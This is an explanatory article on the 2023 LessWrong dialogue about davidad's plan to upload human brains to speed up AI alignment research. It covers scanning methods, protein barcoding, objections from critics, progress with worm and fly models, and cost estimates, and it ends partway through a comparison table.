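# The 2023 LessWrong dialogue on davidad's plan to upload human brains for AI safety

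## What was the dialogue about, and what did davidad propose?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. A person's mind running this way is called an upload. Nobody has made one yet. In May 2023 David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, gave a ten-minute talk on how it might be possible before 2040. On 3 November 2023 LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI, published *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue in which he and three others examined the plan. They were interested in it for AI safety, because uploaded researchers might work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, much faster than researchers with biological brains.

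The LessWrong user jacobjacob organised the dialogue. He thought the proposal was "huge if true", but most people he mentioned it to had not heard of it, and some raised objections that he couldn't answer and davidad's talk didn't address. So he put the questions to davidad directly. davidad (David Dalrymple) had led an international collaboration on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, according to the biography accompanying the talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10 Year AI Timelines* (2023). By November he had stopped working on uploading and moved to ARIA, a British government research funder, to pursue what he called "a completely different plan". He directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme until recently, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution.

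jacobjacob invited two more people. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had written a roadmap for whole-brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2008. The roadmap's conclusion, in the summary given by LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, was that emulating a human brain would be possible before the middle of the century if technical trends held and enough money arrived. Lisa Thiergart came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and had already written about emulation on LessWrong.

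Sandberg, Thiergart and davidad had all spoken at a two-day workshop in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023, which Sandberg co-chaired. The organiser's report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), explains why thirty researchers met to discuss a subject that had not been comprehensively evaluated since the roadmap. Many people had come to expect human-level AI sooner than before, and getting emulations first might lower the danger because an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Foresight attached three conditions to this: AI must not arrive too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and doing so must not create risks of its own.

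davidad's claim for his talk was that it contained the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". The two dates do not fit together well. The title of the talk assumes that there are ten years to go, which runs out in 2033, and Thiergart told the same workshop that she had cut her own estimate for the emergence of dangerous AI from ten years to five. An upload that starts work in 2039 is no help if the trouble starts in 2033.

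### The argument for running researchers faster

jacobjacob's opening argument is short. There seem to be two ways to make the arrival of powerful AI go well: slow down AI progress in general, or speed up alignment research relative to it. Uploading looks like a third. Nobody has to find a way to make alignment researchers more productive per hour of thought, because one could "simply" run them faster (the quotation marks are his). An emulation is software, and its speed depends on the computer under it. At fifty times real time, to take a figure purely for illustration, a team of uploads would get through fifty years of work in one calendar year.

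Uploading is still a way to speed up alignment research, and jacobjacob noted its resemblance to Superalignment, OpenAI's 2023 proposal to build an automated alignment researcher out of AI. That proposal is circular, since somebody must trust the artificial researcher before the research on how to trust it is finished. jacobjacob thought an upload might avoid this problem because it starts out as a human being. He said one might "plausibly think" that this is a better guarantee of its aims than anyone has for a large language model.

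The dialogue's fullest argument for trusting an upload came after jacobjacob asked whether one could skip most of the scanning and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict brain activity instead of the next word. Thiergart disliked the idea because such a system might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in situations its training had not covered. Another participant agreed and distinguished two kinds of prediction. A network trained on recorded activity predicts by induction, so biases from its training will affect its predictions about new cases. With data on the physical structure that produces the activity, one can deduce what the brain will do, much as an engineer with a full circuit diagram can work out the response to an untested signal. On this view, the reason to trust an upload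 is that it copies the brain's machinery as well as its behaviour, which is also why the plan calls for such a detailed scan.

The participants did not take the safety argument much further than that exchange. jacobjacob divided the dialogue into six parts, and the other five are about feasibility: what could block the plan, how AI might speed it up, what it would cost, and what to do first. Nobody estimated how much computing power an upload would need to run, let alone to run faster than real time. Nor did anyone compare uploading at length with direct alignment research, which works on AI systems without first emulating a person. Readers took that up in the comments, where davidad himself doubted that uploads would save the world, and other writers continued in later posts. One of these, Steven Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023),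 appeared within a day.

### What there is to copy

The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection between them, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. A neuron is a cell that combines the signals it receives and, if the total is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a very narrow gap. The pulse makes the sending cell release chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. These bind to receptors on the other neuron, which turn the chemical signal back into an electrical one.

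davidad did not think a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses, would be enough. He wanted the scan to also show how much of each of many kinds of transmembrane protein a neuron has, and where on the membrane they are. Transmembrane proteins sit in the cell's outer membrane and reach through it. They include receptors and also ion channels, which let charged atoms in and out, and this shapes the electrical pulse. davidad wanted this detail because two synapses of the same shape could respond differently if their receptors differ. Other neuroscientists think the scan would need less detail than this, or more.

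This requirement limits which microscopes are useful. An ordinary light microscope can distinguish proteins through immunofluorescence, in which a fluorescent dye is attached to an antibody that binds to only one kind of protein. But it cannot resolve details finer than about 200 nanometres across and 1,000 in depth, which Tavakoli, in *Dense, synapse-level reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue with light microscopy*, calls far too coarse for densely labelled neurons. An electron microscope shows the tissue's structure very sharply but needs other methods to show which molecules are where. Dalrymple therefore listed electron microscopy with a stain for lipids, the fatty molecules that make up most of a membrane, among the approaches that would not work.

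Davidad's preferred method was expansion microscopy. A technician soaks preserved tissue in a gel and then makes the gel swell, which moves the parts of the tissue away from one another. The dialogue assumes that the tissue expands to eleven times its original size in each direction. A detail 20 nanometres wide then becomes 220 nanometres wide, just large enough to see with ordinary light. The volume to be imaged also grows by a factor of about 1,300 (11 × 11 × 11). The plan would use light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of a sample at a time. To tell many proteins apart, it also needs protein barcoding, a labelling scheme that gives each kind of protein its own combination or sequence of colours.

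The alternative in the dialogue is synchrotron imaging. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. These pass deep into tissue, and a computer can reconstruct a three-dimensional picture from views taken at many angles, as in a CT scan. Logan Collins of Washington University presented a version that combined this with expansion at the Oxfordshire workshop. It could be far faster than light microscopy, but the beam has a single wavelength and few kinds of atom could serve as distinguishable labels, so using even a handful of different protein tags would be difficult.

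### The steps of the plan

Foresight's summary of the talk names the components of the plan without arranging them as a procedure. Taken together with the details in the dialogue, they come to this:

1. Record the activity of a small piece of living human tissue. It can be a slice of brain or an organoid, a small piece of brain-like tissue grown in the laboratory from human cells. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so a dye that brightens in the presence of calcium lets a microscope watch the cells fire. An organoid can be small and transparent enough for the microscope to see all of it at once.
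2. Kill and preserve the same piece of tissue, slice it, and scan its structure, including its proteins.
3. Train a machine-learning model on many such pairs until it can work out the activity from the structure.
4. Preserve a whole human brain and scan it in the same way. This destroys the brain. Nobody can image a human brain at this level of detail in one piece, because it is too thick and opaque, as MIT IMES's *Technologies enable 3D imaging of whole human brain hemispheres at subcellular resolution* explains. Machines would have to slice it automatically and share the slices out among a very large number of microscopes.
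5. Apply the rule from step 3 to the scan from step 4, and run the resulting model on a computer. Dalrymple expected difficulty here too, because brain regions are so densely connected that moving data between the parts of the simulation becomes a problem of its own.

The small samples are necessary because a dead brain does nothing. A scan of it shows parts in their places, and somebody has to supply the knowledge of how those parts behave. In the dialogue davidad described the rule as a mapping from an annotated network (the connections, plus the density of each protein) to a system of ordinary differential equations, that is, equations for how each quantity changes from one instant to the next. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron's membrane, a standard one in neuroscience, shows what such an equation looks like:

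C dV/dt = I − Σₖ gₖ (V − Eₖ)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current arriving from elsewhere, such as synapses. The sum runs over the types of ion channel. For each type k, gₖ measures how easily current flows through all the channels of that type together, and Eₖ is the voltage at which their current drops to zero. The value of gₖ depends on how many of these channels the membrane has and how they open and close. A good enough scan could show how many there are, but the recordings of living tissue have to supply how they open and close, because a scan of dead tissue can't show that.

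The plan relies partly on induction, because it applies a rule learned from samples to a brain that was never recorded alive. Presumably the hope is that a rule about membranes and synapses will carry over from an organoid to a person more safely than a rule about whole patterns of thought would. That seems reasonable but needs to be tested.

The first test is whether the model, given only the scan of an organoid, reproduces the activity that the microscope recorded before the organoid died. One participant pointed out that this test is limited because an organoid does not perform any function, so there is only a pattern of firing to match. With a worm, one could check whether the upload remembers where the animal had learnt to forage. Sandberg had suggested another test, the "neural pretty-printer", which needs no tissue. It involves taking an artificial neural network that performs a known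 computation, rewriting it as a network of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, folding that into a plausible three-dimensional shape and generating fake scans of it. The test is whether the decoding software can recover the original network from those scans. This would catch errors in the software, but it could not reveal a biological mechanism that nobody had thought to include in the fake.

A faster variant of the plan depends on whether a cell's shape and the size of its synapses predict its receptor densities. If they do, a project would need slow expansion microscopy only for samples from each region of the brain, and the synchrotron could scan the rest. The samples would serve as what the dialogue calls a "Rosetta stone" for translating shape into protein. Researchers must first measure the proteins to find out whether shape predicts them.

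jacobjacob also asked what davidad would set in motion in his first week with $1 billion, if he were a second General Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. That sum would pay for research and not for the full scan, which the dialogue priced at roughly a hundred times as much. davidad said that he would start several focused research organisations, each under a technical leader with one problem to solve, and he named ten things for them to do:

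- develop serial barcodes, where one washes out a set of dyes and puts in the next;
- develop parallel barcodes, where one joins several dyes into a single multicoloured label;
- build a synchrotron beamline only for brains, to improve speed, tissue stability and barcoding;
- grow organoids with a wide range of human neural cell types;
- buy a handful of light-sheet microscopes, one to record living organoids and several to scan expanded ones;
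- recruit a machine-learning team for the mapping from structure to activity;
- design robotic assembly lines to manufacture light-sheet microscopes;
- finish the upload of *C. elegans*;
- take a long shot on magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head;
- take another on neural dust, tiny implanted sensors that report by ultrasound, although his talk had listed this among the methods that would not work, at least alone.

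Three of the ten involve barcoding. davidad had opened the technical discussion by calling it the main blocker. He said that if people tried the plan and it failed, the most likely reason would be that they could not label enough kinds of transmembrane protein.

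## What would a scan have to record for the emulation to work?

davidad wanted the scan to record transmembrane proteins because of an argument about speed. He called it the standard argument for leaving most of the brain's material out of an emulation, including the chemical marks on DNA and the networks of genes that regulate one another. As he gave it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, it runs roughly like this:

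1. People react quickly, so the individual neurons involved must respond more quickly still.
2. In so short a time a chemical cannot diffuse far. It can cross the tiny gap at a synapse and not much more.
3. Any fast process away from a synapse must therefore be electrical.
4. Electrical signals depend on differences in voltage, and in brain tissue a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane.
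5. So all the information processing in cognition depends on what happens at membranes and synapses.

A rough calculation supports the second premise. A molecule takes about x²/2D seconds to diffuse a distance x, where D measures how readily it spreads and is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second for a small molecule in water. Such a molecule crosses a 20-nanometre synaptic gap in less than a millionth of a second, but it needs about a tenth of a second to cross a cell body 10 micrometres wide and a quarter of an hour to travel a millimetre. A person can press a button a few tenths of a second after seeing a light, and many neurons have to fire one after another in that time. The argument therefore looks sound for quick reactions, but its conclusion also covers slow thinking, and most of the critics objected to that part.

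People who accept the argument often conclude that a scan needs to record only shape and wiring. davidad called this "a highly unwarranted leap" because it leaves out the proteins that control a membrane's electrical activity. He expected many kinds of protein to be unimportant, or similar enough to lump together. But he bet that at least dozens affect the computation differently, because some excite and others inhibit, and they act over different timescales and respond to different ions.

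Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who wrote a book about connectomes, has a hypothesis that would make scanning easier. As davidad described it, the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, cells of one type behave in much the same way at every synapse, and a cell's shape reveals its type. davidad thought this unlikely because experience changes individual synapses. He thought that memories (as opposed to skills) are stored largely in the relative densities of receptors at synapses, so two cells of the same type could hold different memories. He allowed that, with luck, the size of a synapse might carry the same information as its receptor densities.

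davidad put the chance that neurons' membrane proteins would be a blocker at about 70%, and the chance for glia, the brain's other cells, at about 30%. These are separate guesses, and he didn't derive either one. Thiergart had brought up glia because they influence synaptic plasticity and how fast neurons conduct signals. davidad answered that whatever glia compute probably depends on their own membrane proteins, and that glia lie in the tissue the project has to scan anyway. That answer covers recording glia, but somebody would still have to work out how they behave, and neuroscientists have studied them much less than neurons.

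### Labelling dozens of proteins

davidad thought a project might combine his two ideas for barcoding, serial and parallel. Each could fail in its own way.

Serial barcoding stains and images the proteins three or four at a time, with a wash between rounds. Repeated washing may damage the tissue, and stain from one round may linger into the next. A computer also has to line up the images precisely enough to put every protein at the right synapse. Each round adds the price of imaging the tissue again.

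Parallel barcoding would label everything at once, with a different combination of dyes for each kind of protein. Five dyes, each present or absent, give 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1, since at least one dye must be present). Biologists already tell cells apart by mixtures of colours, but a cell has room for separate dye molecules. A receptor is far too small for that, so all the dyes have to sit in a single molecule. davidad called chemistry his weakness and was unsure whether this would work. Dyes a few nanometres apart tend to pass energy to one another, which would change the colours. And if two tagged proteins are too close together for the microscope to separate, their combined colours may match the code for a third.

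The clearest progress since 2023 has been in serial staining. In *Multiplexed expansion revealing for imaging multiprotein nanostructures in healthy and diseased brain*, Kang, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) expanded a specimen of mouse brain about twentyfold in each direction, then stained it for more than 20 proteins in up to ten rounds. To check whether washing between rounds did harm, they stained for the same two synaptic proteins seven times and found about as many spots of protein in the later rounds as in the first. With their strictest protocol, the median error in aligning two rounds was 25 nanometres, roughly the width of a synaptic gap. Alignment is hard at this scale because the usual landmarks, cell nuclei and blood vessels, are too sparse near a synapse. *Highly accurate image registration for 3D multiplexed cyclic imaging using dense labeling* addresses this by staining proteins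 of every kind, which puts landmarks everywhere.

Twenty proteins is nearly the "dozens" davidad had in mind, though some of the twenty are scaffolding proteins and are not in the membrane. The bigger difficulty is measuring how much of each protein is present, which he also needs to know. The natural measure is the stain's brightness, but Kang and colleagues do not claim that brightness stays constant from one round to the next, so they use more reliable measures such as the number and volume of the spots.

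Another advance, reported in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), uses barcodes to identify cells, whereas davidad wanted barcodes that identify proteins. The researchers injected viruses into a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, so that its neurons produced random combinations of 18 artificial proteins. They then imaged those proteins and five natural synaptic proteins in 12 rounds. Each neuron's combination serves as a barcode that helps software follow its fibres through a tangle of others, which made tracing eight times as accurate. Only one of the five natural proteins is part of a neurotransmitter receptor. The imaged volume was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

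More expansion might eventually make colour codes unnecessary. *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy* (Del Valle Batalla, 2026) describes a preprint that reports expanding specimens more than a thousandfold. A standard microscope might then be able to make out the amino acids of a single protein, which would help identify it.

### Can shape stand in for protein?

The "Rosetta stone" shortcut would predict most receptor densities from synapse shape. To test it, one would measure shape and receptors at the same synapses, fit a rule to some of them, and check how well it predicts receptor densities at the rest. The test requires barcoding, so davidad's plan depended on barcoding even if the shortcut worked.

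There is some evidence for the shortcut. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, cite work in which, for some classes of synapse, the synapse's size and the types of cell it joins predict a substantial fraction of the variation in the receiving cell's response. In other classes, they write, synapses that look alike can behave differently. They also warn that "receptor number" is not the same as "synaptic weight", because how a cell assembles, anchors and regulates its receptors also matters. Even a perfect count might therefore leave the strength of a synapse uncertain, which is a problem for davidad's full plan as well as the shortcut.

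Kording and colleagues' own proposal is close to the third step of davidad's plan. They want to train a model to predict the numbers a simulation needs from structure with labelled proteins, and to estimate how uncertain each number is. The training data must pair structure with electrical behaviour in the same piece of tissue, for hundreds of classes and states of synapse, each under several experimental disturbances. Nobody has such a dataset. They would start with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the pulses coming out, and they accept that the programme fails if it cannot work there. Edward Boyden, whose laboratory developed expansion microscopy, co-authored this proposal and the papers reporting Kang's and Park's experiments, so these three sources of support are not independent.

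### Closing the loop

Sandberg agreed that barcoding was likely to block the project, but thought a vaguer problem was even more likely to. The project has to repeatedly experiment on living tissue, scan it, simulate it and compare the results, sometimes with a new kind of scan. He feared that nobody would manage to get this whole cycle working. He said that clever people are good at solving well-defined problems, but that setting up a research pipeline that keeps producing such problems is not itself a well-defined problem.

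If a simulation disagreed with the recording, researchers would look for mistakes in the simulator, then in the scan, then in the recording, and only then suspect that the scan had missed something the brain uses. AI assistants could speed up the checking. Deciding what might be missing is harder, and a worry raised in the dialogue was that researchers would endlessly adjust parameters until a bad model fit. This is easy to do with brain models because many different settings can produce the same activity, as Kording and colleagues also stress.

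davidad shared the worry and offered organoids as the answer, since a laboratory could run the full loop on them again and again. When another participant suggested engineering them to make the scan easier, for example by making the interesting parts of the synapse glow, he was wary. The organoids are there to test methods meant for an ordinary human brain, which will have had no such help. He also knew of nobody who was trying to "upload an organoid".

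Matching an organoid's activity might prove little, because an organoid has no behaviour to get right. One example in the dialogue was oscillation, which occurs in almost any neural system with feedback. A simulated organoid that oscillates has therefore passed an easy test, and only behaviour could show which rhythms matter. Thiergart had a related concern that a small sample of brain may not act normally without signals from the rest. Sandberg's fake scans of artificial networks do at least have a known function to recover.

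### Processes that take minutes or hours

In the comments, the LessWrong user Tsvi objected that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes, whereas the speed argument concerns reactions of a few seconds. Longer thinking may depend on changes that are not electrical, such as synaptic plasticity. Another commenter, aysja, gave the example of how *C. elegans* learns about temperature. Part of this learning happens inside single neurons, takes several hours, and requires the neurons to make new proteins. As aysja understood it, these proteins are not the transmembrane ones.

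davidad did not dispute the point about learning. He replied that uploads made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories". That leaves the speed argument supporting something narrower, a copy that keeps the memories and habits it had at death and thinks with those. Whether such an upload would be useful is a separate question. How long it could think before the missing processes began to matter is also unknown.

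Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, went further in his reply of 3 November 2023. He argued that nobody will emulate a brain without first understanding what its parts are for, and gave eight supporting examples.

One example is the release of milk during nursing. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to program directly, but getting it to emerge from a model of the individual neurons took Gareth Leng's group and others decades. Their 2008 model had to include two chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and had to let chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse. These neurons are unusually easy to study, and the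 researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. Somebody emulating an unfamiliar circuit would have neither advantage.

Another concerns food aversion. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid it in future, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a probable mechanism in 2015. A new taste sets off two molecular changes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin within half an hour, and one wears off after about three hours, the other after about eight. An upload doesn't need food aversions, but Byrnes suspected that something similar makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday. This is also a problem for the organoid experiments, because a short recording of a neuron may make no sense if its response depends on what happened five hours earlier.

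His broadest example is the metabotropic receptor. An ionotropic receptor lets charged atoms through and is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor starts a chain of reactions inside the cell, which can change almost anything, including which genes are active, over almost any length of time. davidad's scan would count these receptors, because they are also transmembrane proteins, but it would not show which reactions they start. Researchers would have to find that out by experiment for each kind of neuron that has them.

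Byrnes's other examples were an odd three-neuron synapse in the thalamus, two circuits that were hard to model even for people who knew what the circuits did, the unfinished worm upload, information stored in the cell nucleus, and glia whose gene activity changes over hours. These examples challenge the plan's assumption that describing the brain's parts is easier than understanding how the brain works. Byrnes estimated that the number of functional circuits is in the low thousands at most, since only about 20,000 genes have to specify them and the rest of the body. There might be just as many peculiar parts. Until a simulation behaves correctly, its makers cannot tell whether they have measured the right things, which is close to Sandberg's worry.

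The examples show that slow and strange mechanisms exist, but not how badly a person's thinking would suffer over an afternoon without them. Byrnes himself believes human learning happens mainly in and around synapses. He also wanted the scanning to go ahead, because a human connectome is the first step with or without reverse engineering, and he thought it was the slow and expensive step.

Two years later, specialists had not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call this a central unresolved question in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and they include specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond) among the unknowns. Kording and colleagues list hours-long plasticity, gene activity and glial rhythms among the things a scan of dead tissue may miss.

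### What worms and flies have shown

aysja's advice was to finish the worm before attempting anything larger. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same for worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies: record activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual, then find out which details a model can do without. Such datasets are still very rare, and most connectomes carry few molecular labels.

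*C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped the wiring of about ten individuals, but the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations that combine models of the nervous system and the body now reproduce basic behaviours. This is progress since 2023, but reproducing basic behaviours is a much easier test than the dialogue's test of foraging memory.

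In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. In its video a simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited achievement than the announcement suggested. The brain is an existing model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from a real fly's connectome. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold, and the model leaves out the variety of ion channels. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals between this brain and a simulated body. The team reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and chose by hand how strongly these affect turning or speed.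 Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual signals are so far "somewhat 'decorative'", and plasticity and learning are "largely missing", so this fly has no evident way to form a lasting memory.

Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence of an accurate brain model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of its motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, but they called it biologically meaningless because a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome and worked equally well. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus raised the same doubt about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’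 raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded there that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The release of a male fly's complete connectome then prompted many online demonstrations, including a fly brain that seemed to play a video game. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) read the source code he could find, reported that most of the demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

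Shiu's brain model, which predates the video and has no body, is better evidence from the fly. Stimulating the model's sugar-tasting neurons activates the neurons that drive feeding, and something similar happens with touch and grooming. The model produces these results using the wiring and an estimate of which neurotransmitter each neuron uses, without receptor densities. A connectome therefore seems more useful for emulating inborn reflexes than davidad's argument would suggest. But he wanted receptor data mainly because of memory, and a model that barely learns can't be used to test whether memory requires it.

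## What would the scan cost, and could it be done by 2040?

jacobjacob thought that "15 years and ~$500B" would be hard to sell, and he asked davidad to multiply out his own estimate. davidad had been citing a figure of about $100 billion, which he credited to Rob McIntyre and Michael Andregg, but he had never done the sum himself. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* he did it like this:

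1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Expansion makes it 11 times as large in each direction, which brings the volume to about 1.9 cubic metres.
3. A light-sheet microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so one microscope would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds. That is nearly 6 million microscope-years, where a microscope-year is what one microscope can image in a year of continuous work.
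4. To finish in ten years, the project needs about 600,000 microscopes.
5. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

davidad left out research and the cost of running the project, because he thought the microscopes would be the expensive part. The sum also assumes that all 600,000 are ready on the first day. A ten-year scan that ends before 2040 has to start before 2030, and a five-year scan could start later but would need twice as many microscopes. At one per square metre, 600,000 would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side, roughly the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada.

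The dialogue also mentions 100,000 microscopes, a number from a separate calculation for electron microscopes. One electron microscope would need 600,000 years to do the scan, so 100,000 could finish in six years. At $1 million each, they would again cost $100 billion in total. They would probably not show the receptors.

### The $3 billion alternative

davidad then did the same sum for synchrotron imaging. The tissue still has to expand elevenfold, because the X-ray method he had in mind records voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 300 nanometres wide, too coarse to measure a synapse. He took the current speed to be 600 seconds per cubic millimetre and thought a tenfold improvement uncontroversial. At 60 seconds, 1.9 billion cubic millimetres take about 3,600 years on one beamline, the station where a synchrotron's X-rays reach the sample. davidad rounded this to 3,000 years, or 300 beamlines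 for ten years. At $10 million each they cost $3 billion, which he called a bargain. Without the tenfold improvement the bill is about $36 billion.

The cheaper route omits most of the protein labels, so it would be enough for davidad's purposes only if the "Rosetta stone" shortcut works.

Logan Collins was far more optimistic about the speed. In *Mapping the Human Brain with Expansion X-ray Microscopy* (2023), he estimated that a single optimised beamline could image a human brain, expanded fourfold, in about a year. His essay *Feasibility of mapping the human brain with expansion x-ray microscopy* put the price at roughly $10 million. Fourfold expansion gives voxels of 75 nanometres, which davidad thought might be enough for a rough connectome but not for measuring the size of a synapse. Collins replied in the comments that he now had estimates for elevenfold expansion and 27-nanometre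 voxels, and was still aiming for one year.

The two estimates for the same tissue differ by more than a thousandfold. davidad guessed that Collins was assuming several possible improvements would all work together. He had seen claims that a hundredfold gain over current machines was feasible, but even then the scan would take about 360 beamline-years.

Collins expects much of the gain to come from larger detectors. Doubling a detector's width and height doubles the number of views needed but multiplies the volume in view by eight, so imaging becomes four times as fast. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, gives the best current speed as about half a cubic millimetre a minute, five times the speed davidad started from. At that rate, imaging the expanded brain would take about 7,200 beamline-years. Cutting that to one beamline-year would require a detector about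 85 times as wide and as tall, and a beam that could light all of it just as brightly.

The same paper contains the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue, but the work is at an early stage. Collins had a piece of mouse cortex expanded 18-fold and then stained with gold, which shrank it to about eightfold expansion. A laboratory X-ray machine showed the cell bodies as dark spots but no axons, dendrites or synapses, because gold had settled in the wrong places. The stain also reached only the edge of the sample. A synchrotron's much stronger beam would destroy the gel unless somebody finds a way to protect it, probably by freezing. A $20,000 grant from the Foresight Institute funded the whole project.

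Larger projects are also working on X-ray imaging of brain tissue. The Francis Crick Institute's *Can X-rays reveal how the brain is wired?* (2026) describes one led by Andreas Schaefer and Chris Jacobsen and funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which aims to image large pieces of mouse brain in as much detail and as quickly as possible. Speed is still a serious limit. One high-resolution X-ray method can take days to image a piece of tissue 10 micrometres thick, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*. The institute expects its upgraded synchrotron to help.

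### Would mass production bring the price down?

One participant in the dialogue pointed out that microscopes should get cheaper as factories make more of them. He assumed an experience curve on which the price falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles. Making 600,000 microscopes takes about 19 doublings, so the last ones would cost 1.4% as much as the first.

Nobody in the dialogue added up the total, but the curve is enough to calculate it. If the first microscope costs P, the nth costs P × n^(−0.32), because log₂ 0.8 is about −0.32. The cost of N microscopes is then roughly

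P × N^0.68 / 0.68

With P at $200,000 and N at 600,000, this comes to $2.4 billion, a fiftieth of davidad's figure. But $200,000 is the price of a microscope today, which already reflects some of the savings manufacturers gain with experience. If 600 comparable instruments exist and the next one costs $200,000, making 600,000 more doubles cumulative production only ten times, and the total is about $19 billion. If 6,000 exist, the total is about $39 billion.

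The price of parts suggests that even $19 billion is too low. The last microscopes would cost less than $3,000 each on the $2.4 billion version of the curve, and about $21,000 each on the $19 billion version. The LessWrong user djbinder estimated in the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) that the components of 16,000 fast microscopes would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, or at least $60,000 per microscope. At that price, the parts for 600,000 microscopes would cost more than $36 billion. Lasers and cameras may get cheaper too, but many other industries already buy them, so one project's orders would lower their price more slowly.

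Two other corrections raise the cost. First, the $120 billion pays for only one imaging pass, but davidad wanted to tell dozens of proteins apart. If a microscope can distinguish four kinds per pass, 24 kinds take six passes. The scan would then take 60 years with the same microscopes, or ten years with 3.6 million of them, which would cost $720 billion before any discount. Parallel barcoding would avoid the extra passes if the chemistry works. Second, microscopes wear out. djbinder assumes they last three to five years, so a ten-year scan would have to replace them at least once.

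### Newer estimates

djbinder's memo has the most useful update to davidad's number. djbinder wrote it with the AI model Claude, but describes the ideas as entirely human and only the appendices as mostly Claude's work. It starts from the method in Tavakoli's article, which expands tissue 16-fold and has already traced densely packed neurons. A standard microscope imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain takes about 900,000 microscope-years, less than a sixth of what davidad's sum implied, even though the tissue swells more. The microscope covers expanded tissue about 17 times as fast as he had assumed.

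djbinder then supposes that somebody combines this preparation with the optics of ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that records voxels 56 times as fast. That brings the figure down to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost of a one-year scan to about $4 billion. Nobody has combined them yet, and there is a reason to doubt that it will be easy. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because its voxels would be too coarse even after 24-fold expansion.

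The tissue would have to swell about 77-fold to meet their criterion for tracing neurons. Scanning a brain that large would take about 30,000 microscope-years at the microscope's top speed of 50 cubic centimetres a day. This rough estimate is close enough to 16,000 to suggest that djbinder has the right order of magnitude, if the tissue can be expanded that far.

The fastest option that Collins and colleagues included needs 11,363 microscope-years. It uses a light-sheet microscope with very fine resolution and a gel that breaks down under ultraviolet light. The microscope images the top layer, then the light removes that layer to expose the next. This looks like a poor fit for davidad's plan, because a layer can't be washed and restained after it is removed. All the protein labels would have to be in place before imaging starts.

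The table compares the cost of the instruments for a ten-year scan with one pass, buying each instrument once at its present price.

| Route | Instrument-years | Instrument cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad's light-sheet estimate | 6 million | $120 billion | Labels for dozens of proteins |
| Tavakoli's method, scaled up by djbinder | 900,000 | about $27 billion at $300,000 each | Any use on a large volume |
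| Fastest electron microscope in Collins and colleagues | 333,000 | $17 billion | Most protein information |
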